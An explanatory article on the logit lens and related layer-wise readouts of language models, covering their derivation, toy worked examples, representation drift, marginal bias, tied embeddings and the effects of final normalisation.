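# Known limitations of layer-wise readouts in language models

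## What is a layer-wise readout, and what does it take for granted?

A layer-wise readout turns the internal state of a language model, partway through its computation, into a ranked list of words. Normally, a stack of layers transforms the input text into numbers, and after the last layer a final set of weights converts those numbers into a prediction of what comes next. A readout applies these final weights to the numbers from a middle layer instead. The best-known readout, the logit lens, dates from 2020.

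Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network computes its output, use the logit lens because it takes very little compute and its results are easy to read. They have also based large claims on such readouts. *MicroLens* (2026), a paper about a tool for inspecting model states, mentions two of these claims, that multilingual models pass through English and that models resolve multi-step questions internally. How well a readout supports such claims depends on what it measures.

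### The parts of the model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position, it gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. GPT-2, the model on which the logit lens was first demonstrated, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream at each token position, and the value of that vector at one layer and one position is the state. In the largest version of GPT-2, the state is a list of 1,600 numbers. It starts as the embedding of the current token, a vector stored for that token in a table. Each layer then computes an update and adds it to the state. One part of the layer, attention, brings in information from earlier positions, and another part, a small feed-forward network, works on each position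 alone. The state after any layer is therefore the sum of the embedding and all the updates so far. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives this sum in full. Its picture of the residual stream as a shared channel between the model's components comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021).

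After the last layer, the final normalisation brings the state to a standard size. RMSNorm divides the state by the root mean square of its entries, while LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of the entries and then divides by their standard deviation. Both usually then multiply each entry by a learned factor. Next, the model applies the unembedding matrix, $W_U$, which has one row per vocabulary token. The dot product of a token's row with the normalised state is that token's logit, a score that can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

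Sorting the tokens by logit gives each one a rank, with rank 1 for the top token. To compare two whole distributions, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For the model's final distribution $p$ and a readout's distribution $q$ it is

$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log_2 \frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The base-2 logarithm makes the unit bits. The value is the average number of extra bits per token that a code built for $q$ needs when the tokens actually follow $p$. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and swapping $p$ and $q$ generally changes it.

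### Deriving the logit lens

Since every layer only adds to the state, the last state splits into a part that already exists at a given layer and a part still to come. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, derive the logit lens from that split. Write $h_\ell$ for the state after layer $\ell$, and $F_k$ for the vector that layer $k$ adds. In a model with $L$ layers the final logits are

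$$\text{logits} = W_U\,\text{norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k(h_{k-1})\Big).$$

This is exact for any choice of $\ell$. Setting all the later outputs to zero leaves

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell).$$

The result is the prediction that the model would make if the layers after $\ell$ added nothing to the residual stream. The model itself never computes these scores, which *What do your logits know?* (2026) calls pseudo-logits. The formula includes the normalisation because the unembedding was trained on normalised states, as *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) explains. Some accounts, including the survey by Barez and colleagues, leave out the normalisation and write $W_U h_\ell$.

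The derivation applies to pre-LayerNorm transformers, which normalise the input to each layer but not the running sum. Most leading models have this design. The derivation is weaker where it replaces the later layers' contribution with zero. Belrose and colleagues call this replacement somewhat arbitrary, because the later layers may add a vector that is far from zero on average. In that case, the state at layer $\ell$ does not resemble the states that the final weights were trained on.

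A toy model with a three-number state and a three-token vocabulary ("spider", "legs" and "eight") shows the arithmetic. It must complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Halfway through the layers, its state is (5, −1, 1). The squares of the entries sum to 27, so their mean is 9 and the root mean square is 3. RMSNorm, with all learned factors equal to 1, gives (5/3, −1/3, 1/3). The unembedding row for "spider" is (1, 0, 1), so its logit is 5/3 + 1/3 = 2. The other two tokens get logits of 1 and 0 in the same way. Softmax divides $e^2 = 7.39$ by the sum of the three exponentials, $7.39 + 2.72 + 1 = 11.11$, which gives "spider" a probability of 0.67.

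If the remaining layers add (−6, 6, 0), the last state is (−1, 5, 1). It has the same root mean square as the earlier state, but the order of the tokens reverses.

| Token | Row of $W_U$ | Middle layer: logit | Middle layer: probability | Final output: logit | Final output: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| spider | (1, 0, 1) | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.09 |
| legs | (1, 1, −1) | 1 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.24 |
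| eight | (0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0.09 | 2 | 0.67 |

The token the model outputs, "eight", ranks third in the middle-layer readout. The KL divergence between the final distribution and the readout is 1.66 bits.

### What nostalgebraist saw in GPT-2

The logit lens comes from nostalgebraist's 2020 blog post *interpreting GPT*. Nostalgebraist ran the 48-layer GPT-2 on part of the GPT-3 paper's abstract and printed the readout's top token at every second layer. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense, such as "Garland". Later layers gave shallow guesses (words of the right part of speech or register) and then better ones, although not every position went through all of these phases.

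Even the wrong guesses tended to make sense. After "GPT-3, an", the top guess in some layers was "enormous" or "massive". After "aut", it was "oreceptor" before it became "oregressive", the correct ending of "autoregressive". After "model with 175", it was "million" and later a comma, when the true next word was "billion". nostalgebraist also traced the rank of the model's final top token back through the layers. By the middle of the network, the model had usually ruled out most candidates, even where the order of the leading ones was still wrong. The KL divergence from the final output also fell fairly smoothly with depth.

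GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a readout taken before the first layer returns the input token. Nostalgebraist expected the readouts to change gradually, with early layers resembling the input and late layers the output. Instead, after a single layer the readout already looked more like the final output, 47 layers later, than like the input. Nostalgebraist speculated that GPT "thinks in predictive space" and uses its layers to refine guesses. Two commenters then pointed out that KL divergence, the measure used, is not a distance and that the choice of reference matters. When nostalgebraist measured everything against the input instead, the first jump was still there but far smaller. Input tokens often kept ranks in the hundreds or thousands, which is quite high in a vocabulary of 50,000.

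Much of the logit lens's appeal was that it added so little to the model. The usual alternative was a probe, a separate classifier that a researcher trains on labelled examples to detect some property in one layer's states. *Lenses*, a teaching chapter by Goswami and Bompilwar (2024), explains that the logit lens needs no labels or extra classifier because it reuses the model's own output head. It has no free parameters, so it cannot learn an answer that the model lacks.

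The lens could also easily have failed. nostalgebraist imagined a network that performs the same computation as GPT-2 but rotates the state in some arbitrary way at every layer. The readout would be gibberish even though no information was lost. Such a network is unlikely, partly because each layer adds to its input, so keeping the existing coordinates is the easy default. Training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. These tendencies explain the smooth progress in GPT-2 reasonably well, but they don't guarantee it in other models. The lens did much worse on some later models, such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

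### Forecasts and reports

People want two different things from a readout. One is a forecast of the model's output from its state at a given layer. Belrose and colleagues, who have this goal, call the sequence of readouts a "prediction trajectory" and score a readout by how well it agrees with the model's final distribution. The other is a report of what the model is computing at that layer, whether or not it ever appears in the output. Barez and colleagues make the same distinction between what a model is likely to predict and what it is internally computing.

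The two can conflict, as they do in the toy model. Its middle-layer readout ranks "spider" first. This is a good report, because the model has to identify the animal before it can count the legs, but it is a poor forecast. A different readout, which adds the fixed vector (−6, 6, 0) to the state before normalising, gives a perfect forecast on this prompt, with a KL divergence of zero, but ranks "spider" last.

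*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. It compares the logit lens with two proposed repairs. The tuned lens (2023) trains a map for each layer to match the final output, and the paper's own Jacobian lens corrects each layer with an average derivative. The tuned lens predicted the next token best at every depth. The team also used six sets of prompts with a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the output. The tuned lens was the worst at ranking that concept near the top of its list. The Jacobian lens was the best at this, but through most of the network it was the worst at predicting the next token. In one prompt, the model had to identify Mars to reach the answer "red". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38 per cent of the model's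 depth onwards. The logit lens showed "Mars" and then "red", but only in the upper layers; below 58 per cent it gave fragments such as "vah". The team designed the Jacobian lens and chose the prompts, so the size of the gaps deserves some caution, but it is not very surprising that a readout trained to match the output passes over intermediate steps.

A single readout often mixes plausible next words with traces of intermediate steps. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, applies the logit lens to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers, on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The lower layers give bland continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. "Eight" is a plausible next word, but "spider" makes sense only as a trace of the intermediate step. The readout does not mark this difference, so a reader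 who did not already know how the puzzle works would have to guess.

A full report would also have to show that the model uses what the readout finds, which the logit lens cannot do. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) describes a high score as representational evidence, not causal evidence. The score shows that the state lines up with a token's direction, but later layers may still ignore it. Evidence of use has to come from changing the state. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's answer to a question about the number of legs changed from 8 to 6.

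A token's absence from the list is also unreliable evidence. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that information the model uses later may never appear as a top-ranked token, and the original post contains a case that fits. nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a short text about the different meanings of a word, in which the phrase "when people say plasma" occurs twice. The model correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the readout at that position ranked the word low until the very last layers. GPT-2 must have kept the word somewhere to copy it, and later layers did preserve the token strikingly well at the position of the first "plasma".

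### Assumptions built into the formula

During training, a model applies the final normalisation and the unembedding only to the last layer's states. Applying them to earlier states assumes, first, that all layers share the same coordinates. If a lower layer of the toy model stored "spider" just as clearly as before, but with the first two coordinates swapped, its state would be (−1, 5, 1). The readout would then put "eight" on top with a probability of 0.67, an error that would look exactly like a confident early answer. Gurnee and colleagues judge the assumption reasonable in late layers and increasingly poor in earlier ones.

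The logit lens also assumes that the final normalisation suits earlier states. This normalisation scales each entry of the state by its own learned factor, and these factors suit the last state. The logit lens applies the same factors at layer 5 as at layer 45, regardless of how large the entries typically are at each layer.

Reading the top-ranked tokens as the content of the state also assumes that no token has a built-in advantage, but a token's row in the unembedding can give it one. If the row for "legs" in the toy model were twice as long, (2, 2, −2), its logit in the middle layer would rise from 1 to 2 and equal that of "spider", even though the state was the same. Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens systematically favours some tokens over others, compared with the model's final output.

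The readout also assumes that the model stores concepts as directions, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. Apart from the rescaling, a logit measures how far the state points along one fixed direction, so the readout can find only what the model stores in that way. Barez and colleagues find good support for a weak version of the hypothesis, that some concepts have such directions, and substantial evidence against extending it to all concepts. If a model instead marked a concept by a large value in one coordinate, positive or negative, no single row of the unembedding could give that concept a high score in both cases.

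Finally, the concept needs a single-token name. "Photosynthesis" takes several tokens in Claude's vocabulary and so has no row of its own, which means a readout can at best list a fragment of the word. Softmax makes such gaps hard to notice because the probabilities always add up to one over the tokens in the vocabulary. The toy model would divide the probability among "spider", "legs" and "eight" even for a state that encoded the Moon.

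## Why do the last layer's weights misread earlier layers?

The final weights fit only the last layer's states, and earlier states can differ from these in two ways that distort the readout. They may lack a constant vector that the later layers add on every input, which can be fixed by adding that vector. They may also hold the same information in different directions, which takes a change of coordinates to fix.

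### The missing constant

The logit lens leaves out everything that the layers after $\ell$ add to the state. This omitted part splits into an average over many texts and positions, $c_\ell$, and a remainder, $r_\ell$, that differs from one position to the next:

$$h_L = h_\ell + c_\ell + r_\ell, \qquad c_\ell = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k(h_{k-1})\Big].$$

An early readout is meant to leave out the remainder, which is the work the model still has to do on this particular text. The average, however, is the same for every text, so it carries no information about any of them, and omitting it is a mistake. Belrose and colleagues point out that a network may come to depend on this average as a bias term, a fixed offset built into its scores. The rows of the unembedding then give the right scores only when the offset is present.

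Suppose the later layers of the toy model add (0, 3, 0) on average. Its dot products with the three rows are 0 for "spider", 3 for "legs" and 3 for "eight". A readout that omits this vector therefore puts "legs" and "eight" 3 points too low relative to "spider" (before normalisation) on every prompt. Belrose and colleagues' first correction to the logit lens added a learned constant vector for each layer, $b_\ell$, to the state before reading it.

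In the lowest third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, a constant of this kind accounts for nearly all of the difference between the logit lens and the tuned lens. The tuned lens multiplies the state by a matrix and then adds a constant. Gurnee and colleagues found that the matrix has almost no effect at these depths, and when they removed the constant, the KL divergence between the two readouts fell to near zero. The tuned lens still predicts the output better than the logit lens there, but the improvement comes from a correction that is the same for every prompt.

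### Directions that drift

Representation drift is harder to undo. In the earlier example, a lower layer of the toy model stored "spider" with the first two coordinates swapped, as (−1, 5, 1) instead of (5, −1, 1), so the readout returned "eight". Adding (6, −6, 0) would correct that state. But the same swap turns the state for "eight", (−1, 5, 1), into (5, −1, 1), which needs the opposite correction, (−6, 6, 0). No single constant vector can correct both states, but a matrix that swaps the two coordinates back can.

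*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) gives the usual explanation for the failure in middle layers, which is that the residual stream has no privileged basis. The architecture does not single out one set of axes, and nothing in training prevents a middle layer from working in a rotated frame, as long as the layers above it have learned to read that frame.

Belrose and colleagues looked for drift in the largest model of the Pythia suite, a series of open models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They computed a covariance matrix for each layer, which records how every pair of coordinates varies together over many tokens. They then compared the matrices $A$ and $B$ of two layers using the Frobenius cosine similarity,

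$$\frac{\langle A, B\rangle_F}{\|A\|_F\,\|B\|_F},$$

which multiplies matching entries, adds up the products and divides by the sizes of the two matrices. The result is 1 when one matrix is a positive multiple of the other, so a uniform growth in the size of the states does not count as drift. If three independent coordinates have variances of 4, 1 and 1 and the next layer swaps the first two, the similarity drops to (4 + 4 + 1)/18 = 0.5.

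In Pythia 12B, two outlier dimensions that appear at layer 4 dominated the raw comparison of covariance matrices between layers. With those dimensions removed, similarity fell smoothly as the layers got further apart. The covariance at the last layer often differed sharply from that of the layers just before it, which is a problem for a readout whose weights fit only the last layer.

Covariance is indirect evidence, though. If all three variances in the example had been equal, the swap would have left the matrix unchanged. A layer can also change the matrix by adding something new without moving what was already there. The team ran a more direct transfer test, in which they applied the correction learned for one layer to the states of another and measured how much the prediction loss rose. The rise was small between neighbouring layers and tended to be larger where the covariances were less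 alike (a rank correlation of −0.78), so the covariance measure tracks something that matters to a readout.

Gurnee and colleagues' comparison of two lenses shows drift for individual tokens. The logit lens assigns each token its row in the unembedding as a direction. The Jacobian lens assigns it the direction that, on average, raises the token's score after the later layers have run. Without drift, the two directions would largely coincide. In Sonnet 4.5, their cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) was near zero in the lowest third of the network, rose to about 0.7 between roughly 38 and 58 per cent of the depth, and approached 1 in the last few layers. The rise through the middle is better evidence of drift than the low values in the lowest layers, where the Jacobian lens's directions occupy only a small part of the space.

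The smooth progress that nostalgebraist saw in GPT-2 is compatible with a large difference in coordinates between early and late layers if the coordinates change only slightly at each step. Twenty or thirty slight changes can add up to a large one, and the logit lens skips all of them at once. Belrose and colleagues found further support for the smooth picture when they deleted the 32 layers of Pythia 6.9B one at a time. Deleting the first layer did serious damage, but deleting any other barely raised the loss. A layer must therefore be able to work with states from two layers below nearly as well as with those from the layer directly below.

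### Measuring the bias

Marginal bias compares a readout's average predictions with those of the model. For each token $v$, let $p(v)$ be the probability that the final output gives to $v$, averaged over all positions in a corpus, and let $q_\ell(v)$ be the same average for the readout at layer $\ell$. The marginal bias at that layer is

$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q_\ell) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log_2\frac{p(v)}{q_\ell(v)}.$$

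Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, A and B. The final output gives each an average probability of 0.5, while the readout averages 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. The sum is 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.1) = −0.42 + 1.16, or about 0.74 bits.

A missing constant tends to show up in the marginal bias because it favours the same tokens in every text. Drift, however, can leave the marginal bias at zero. Suppose the final output gives A a probability of 0.9 on half of the texts and 0.1 on the other half, and a readout with its directions swapped gives the reverse each time. Both average 0.5, so the marginal bias is zero, yet the readout is off by 2.5 bits on every text. The marginal bias can never exceed the KL divergence at individual positions, averaged over the corpus. A readout with a high marginal bias is therefore a poor forecast, but one with a low marginal bias may be poor too.

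In the best-known measurement, from 2023, Belrose and colleagues read the layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B through the model's own output weights and found a marginal bias of 4 to 5 bits at most layers, lasting until the end of the network. GPT-Neo-2.7B is an open model from 2021, built as a replication of GPT-3. A bias of four bits means that the readout's average probability for a token is too low by a factor of 16, taking a geometric mean weighted by how often the model itself predicts each token. For comparison, the final output of Pythia 160M differed by only 0.0068 bits from that of Pythia 12B, a model 75 times larger, so their average word frequencies were almost identical.

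### GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT

The logit lens also gave poor results on BLOOM, a multilingual open model, and on OPT-125M, the smallest of Meta's OPT models. In more than half of their layers, the top-ranked token was often the one the model had just read rather than a plausible next token. In the 560-million-parameter version of BLOOM, the readout gave this input token a very high probability at many layers and positions. GPT-2's readouts rarely repeat the input token in this way.

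A readout that repeats the input token may well describe the layer's state accurately, even though it is useless as a prediction of the next token. Every state begins as the embedding of the current token, and later layers can only remove that vector by adding something that cancels it. Readouts are hard to interpret because the same kind of word list means different things in different models. The top word may be a guess about the next token in GPT-2 and a leftover from the input in BLOOM. Belrose and colleagues found that the type of information also changes from layer to layer within one model.

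*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors in models, slightly overstates these failures. It cites them as cases where the logit lens "fails entirely" on models such as BLOOM and OPT, but the original wording is that the lens "struggles", and the only OPT model named there is the 125-million-parameter one. OPT-125M and BLOOM 560M are also very small by current standards, so they are weak evidence about whether the lens works on large models.

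### Can a biased readout show beliefs?

In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist described the logit lens as showing what GPT "believes" after each step of processing. Belrose and colleagues argue that marginal bias rules this out, because a rational agent's beliefs should not move in a predictable direction. A forecaster who knows that tomorrow's estimate of the chance of rain will be higher should raise today's estimate. Someone who breaks this rule is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that is sure to lose money.

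In the two-token case, a bookmaker who set prices by the readout would sell a 10-cent ticket that pays one dollar if the next token is B. If real text matches the model's final averages, B comes up half the time, so the buyer gains 40 cents per ticket on average. The buyer can repeat the bet without limit and without looking at the text or the state.

The betting argument shows that the raw logit lens's probabilities for GPT-Neo cannot be the successive beliefs of a rational forecaster of the next token. But the lens computes them by combining the model's state with weights from another layer, so the state could still contain a sensible expectation that the lens distorts. If a missing constant causes the bias, adding that constant back removes the bias without changing the model.

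A readout with zero marginal bias can still be exploited. When the swapped readout described above gives A a probability of 0.1, a bettor should bet on A, because the model's final output will give it 0.9. A coherent forecaster has to meet a stricter condition, which is that across all the texts where the readout gives A a probability p, the final output must also give A an average probability of p. Marginal bias checks only the average over the whole corpus. A readout that gave both tokens 0.5 at every layer before the last would meet the stricter condition but reveal nothing about the computation.

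The standard also may not apply. A rational agent's beliefs change when evidence arrives, but layers 10 and 40 process the same text and differ only in how much computation has been done. Belrose and colleagues give the idea some support by citing work on logical induction, which extends betting standards to reasoners who are still working something out. Still, training rewards only the last layer for good forecasts. A bet on the next token is also the wrong test for a report of intermediate concepts. Someone who bet against "spider" in the toy model's middle layer would usually win, even though "spider" correctly names what the model has computed.

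### The last layer itself

The sharp change in covariance at the end of Pythia 12B suggests that the last layer does something unusual. nostalgebraist had already tried to allow for this in May 2021, in a notebook that applied the lens to models from 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, including GPT-Neo. It included a variant that keeps the last layer and skips only those in between:

$$\text{LogitLens}^{\text{ext}}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\text{norm}\big(h_\ell + F_L(h_\ell)\big).$$

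If the last layer converts states into the form that the unembedding needs, it makes sense to keep that layer when reading earlier states. nostalgebraist reported that the variant that does this helped dramatically with some models. Belrose and colleagues called it only partially successful on GPT-Neo. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 when the input was the abstract of a machine-learning paper. The marginal bias of 4 to 5 bits also comes from this more generous variant. These problems are not very surprising, because the last layer learned to process states from the layer just below it. Giving it a state from layer 10 has the same flaw as giving that state directly to the unembedding, since neither learned to read states from that layer.

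To build the Jacobian lens for Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) took derivatives of the state at the penultimate layer instead of the last. Including the last layer sometimes added noisy artefacts to the lens's word lists. They suggest this may be because that layer specialises in calibrating next-token probabilities and has less to do with meaning. Targeting the penultimate layer also made the lens slightly better at finding known intermediate concepts.

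The two choices suit different purposes. A readout used to forecast the model's output should include whatever the last layer does to put the result in output form, while a readout used as a report has less use for late adjustments to the output probabilities. The 2026 result is modest and covers only the Jacobian lens on one model, so it does not show that the plain logit lens would also improve.

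### Newer and larger models

Oskin recently found the same weakness in the middle layers by comparing the raw logit lens with a linear map learned for each layer. The raw lens had a decoding accuracy of about 0.05 to 0.08 in these layers, and the learned map raised this to between 0.30 and 0.36. The models had only 12 layers and 125 million parameters, less than a tenth as many as the largest GPT-2. They also had an unusual architecture, designed to make individual units readable, and Oskin trained each one only once.

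Oskin gives the example of the prompt "It was the best of times, it was the", which the model completes with "worst". With the raw lens, words related to this answer appear only in layers 9 to 11. With the learned map, "worst" appears at layer 3 and "opposite" at layer 5. Oskin describes this as a gain of six layers. But part of that gain may come from the choice of position, because the raw lens reads each layer's contribution at the end of the prompt, while the learned map reads it at whichever position looks most relevant.

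*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tested the lens on four larger models: Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The test used several hundred prompts of each of five kinds, such as "Paris is the capital of" and "2 + 5 =", and measured the fraction for which the lens's top token was the correct answer. In all four models this fraction was zero for the first 70 to 80 per cent of the layers and then rose steeply. On arithmetic in Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, it was 0.004 at layer 20, 0.264 at layer 21 and 0.686 at layer 23. Two networks that are not transformers, Mamba-1.4B and RWKV-1.6B, showed the same late rise.

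A lens that reads a layer correctly can still score zero, since the model may not have found the answer yet. Comparing two readouts of the same state is more informative. At layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, the raw lens got 26 per cent of the geography prompts right and a tuned lens got 70 per cent, so the state often held the answer in a form that the raw lens missed. With Billa's tuned lenses, however, correct answers first appeared only two to five layers earlier than with the raw lens. Most of the lower layers that had given no correct answers still gave none, so affine drift and a missing constant cannot fully explain their zero scores.

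Billa reports that the logit lens's accuracy drops to zero at the last layer in some models and attributes this to a mismatch in normalisation. For geography on Qwen, the reported accuracy there is 0.002, against 0.576 for the tuned lens. The logit lens figures are hard to accept, because at the last layer the logit lens is by definition the model's own output, so its accuracy has to equal the model's. A measurement error seems likelier than a strange last layer. For example, if the software returns a last state it has already normalised, the lens would normalise it twice. The comparisons at earlier layers do not depend on this.

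How much the raw lens's faults matter also depends on the question being studied. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of when open models can help explain closed ones, repeated a layer-by-layer analysis of yes-or-no questions with tuned lenses in place of the logit lens. The change did not significantly affect the results in an exploratory check on 100 held-out prompts with a single random seed. The result is still plausible, because an analysis that tracks the scores of two fixed labels across inputs is less sensitive to a constant offset than one that identifies the top-scoring word out of 50,000.

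### Do tied embeddings explain GPT-2?

GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, an arrangement called tied embeddings. nostalgebraist called this matrix a "dictionary" for converting between vectors and words at any point. Tied embeddings may explain why GPT-2's earlier layers can be read so well with the unembedding matrix, since a residual stream that starts and ends in the same coordinates probably stays in them throughout.

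Tying does make a difference at the very start. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) compared the input and output matrices of an untied version of OLMo-1B, a small open model. The input and output vectors of the same token had an average cosine similarity of just 0.012, which rose to only 0.574 after the best linear alignment of the two matrices. An untied model therefore has to move from one set of word directions to another across its layers. But tying doesn't constrain the layers in between, and even GPT-2, whose weights are tied, moves away from the input after a single layer.

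Evidence from other models also counts against the explanation. Lopardo and colleagues note that GPT-Neo-2.7B also ties its embeddings, but it is the standard example of the logit lens failing. Among the models that Billa tested, Gemma comes from a family that ties its embeddings and Llama 3 from one that doesn't, yet neither gave any correct answers until late in the network.

Experiments by Lopardo and colleagues suggest that tying may even make early layers harder to read. They trained tuned lenses on a tied and an untied release of OLMo-1B and measured how far the lenses' predictions still were from the model's final output. At the input layer, the gap was about 9.2 bits for the tied model and 7.0 bits for the untied one, and some of the difference persisted through the early layers. Two other pairs, GPT-Neo-2.7B with Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-4B with Qwen3-8B, showed the same pattern. This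 is probably because training shapes the shared matrix more for its output role than for its input role. In the first thousand steps of training a tied OLMo-1B, about 70 per cent of the gradient signal to the matrix came from its role in the output. The early layers then start from vectors that suit prediction better than input.

None of these pairs isolates tying. The two OLMo releases used different versions of the training data, the Qwen models differ in size, and each comparison rests on single training runs. The tuned lens also measures what remains after a correction, not how well the raw lens works. The question still matters in practice because current models differ. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 as tied, and DeepSeek-V3-Base, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2 as untied. A decisive test would train two models that differ only in tying and apply the raw logit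 lens to both. Without such a test, tying can be credited with at most a small part of why the logit lens works well on GPT-2. The other reasons nostalgebraist gives, residual connections and weight decay, do not obviously distinguish GPT-2 from GPT-Neo either.

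## What does the final normalisation do to an intermediate state?

The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to an intermediate state. The normalisation discards the state's length and multiplies each coordinate by a factor that was fitted to the last layer during training. In some models it also adds the same fixed scores to every readout.

For a state $h$ with $d$ entries, LayerNorm is

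$$\text{LayerNorm}(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{h-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i h_i, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (h_i-\mu)^2 + \epsilon},$$

and RMSNorm is

$$\text{RMSNorm}(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{h}{\text{rms}(h)}, \qquad \text{rms}(h) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i h_i^2 + \epsilon}.$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes multiplication of matching entries. The gain $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$ are vectors of $d$ numbers that the model learns in training, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, while Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 use RMSNorm, which usually has no shift.

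### Centring

Subtracting the mean removes the state's component along (1, 1, …, 1), which is one dimension out of 1,600 in the largest GPT-2. A readout loses nothing useful, because every layer of a pre-LayerNorm transformer also subtracts the mean before using the state, so no later layer could have used that component.

*Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) uses this redundancy to work out when RMSNorm can replace LayerNorm without changing a model's predictions. Apart from the shift, the two functions agree whenever the entries average zero. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), which proposed RMSNorm, started from the hypothesis that LayerNorm succeeds because of the rescaling, not the centring.

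### Division erases length

RMSNorm divides a state by its root mean square, so doubling every entry leaves the normalised state unchanged. Before applying the gain, it places every state at distance $\sqrt{d}$ from the origin. In the toy model, the states (5, −1, 1) and (50, −10, 10) both give logits of 2, 1 and 0, with a probability of 0.67 for "spider".

The model's own layers also normalise their inputs, so they cannot read the length directly either, but length still determines how far an update can turn the state. The short and long states have identical readouts. Adding (−6, 6, 0) to the short state gives (−1, 5, 1), and the model answers "eight". Adding the same vector to the long state gives (44, −4, 10), and "spider" still ranks first with a probability of 0.64.

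In real models, the length of the state also changes with depth. Between layers 5 and 41 of the 48-layer GPT-2, it grows by about 4.5 per cent per layer, which compounds to nearly a factor of five. If layer 5 adds a vector that no later layer reinforces, that vector's share of the state therefore falls to about a fifth of its original value by layer 41. One proposed explanation is that layers receive only normalised states, so they can't easily cancel an earlier vector exactly but can easily outweigh it with larger ones. The growth is common but not universal. The first token position follows a different curve, and in some open models the states shrink over part of the network. A logit lens doesn't show these changes because it rescales the states from every layer to the same length.

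### Comparing confidence across layers

Researchers often summarise a readout by its entropy, $-\sum_v q(v)\log_2 q(v)$, which is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely. Because normalisation fixes the state's total length, the entropy also depends on how much of that length lies in directions that the unembedding ignores. Entropy can therefore fall with depth because less of the length lies in those directions, even if the model is not settling on a prediction.

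Suppose the toy model has a fourth coordinate that is zero in every row of the unembedding, so it affects the logits only through the normalisation. The state (5, −1, 1, 0) has a root mean square of 2.60 and gives "spider" a probability of 0.71. Changing the fourth entry to 9 doubles the root mean square, which halves every logit. The probability of "spider" falls to 0.53 and the entropy rises from 1.11 to 1.44 bits, but the order of the tokens stays the same.

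Real models use this mechanism to control their confidence. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies neurons in the last feed-forward network. Each neuron adds its own fixed vector to the state, scaled by how active the neuron is. A few, known as entropy neurons, have unusually large vectors but barely affect any logit directly. In GPT-2 Small, whose states have 768 entries, the unembedding shrinks about a dozen directions almost to zero, and the entropy neurons' vectors lie almost entirely in these directions.

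To test how entropy neurons work, the team fixed each neuron at its average activation and measured the change in the model's loss, then repeated the test with the final LayerNorm's denominator held at its original value. The two measurements did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons. They differed a lot for six entropy neurons, and for some of these, fixing the denominator removed most of the effect. Entropy neurons therefore work mainly by increasing the norm of the state, which reduces the spread of all the logits and changes the top token very little. The team found them in several model families, in models as large as the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2.

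A readout from layer 20 is taken before this adjustment. Some of the state's length also lies in directions that the unembedding ignores, and training has not tuned that share to give sensible probabilities at this layer. Part of the change in entropy between layer 20 and the output may therefore be unrelated to the model learning more about the next word.

Comparing different inputs at the same layer is safer. *LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) trained a classifier to predict whether a model had answered a trivia question correctly from the entropy of the logit-lens readout at each layer and a few related measures. Across six models, the classifier was right in 73 to 78 per cent of cases, whereas always guessing the more common outcome would have been right in 57 to 74 per cent. The classifier can learn a separate threshold for each layer, so it works even if an entropy of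 3 bits means different things at layers 10 and 30.

### A gain fitted to the last layer

Since $W_U(\gamma \odot x)$ equals $(W_U\,\text{diag}(\gamma))\,x$, the gain is in effect part of the unembedding, and it fits earlier states no better.

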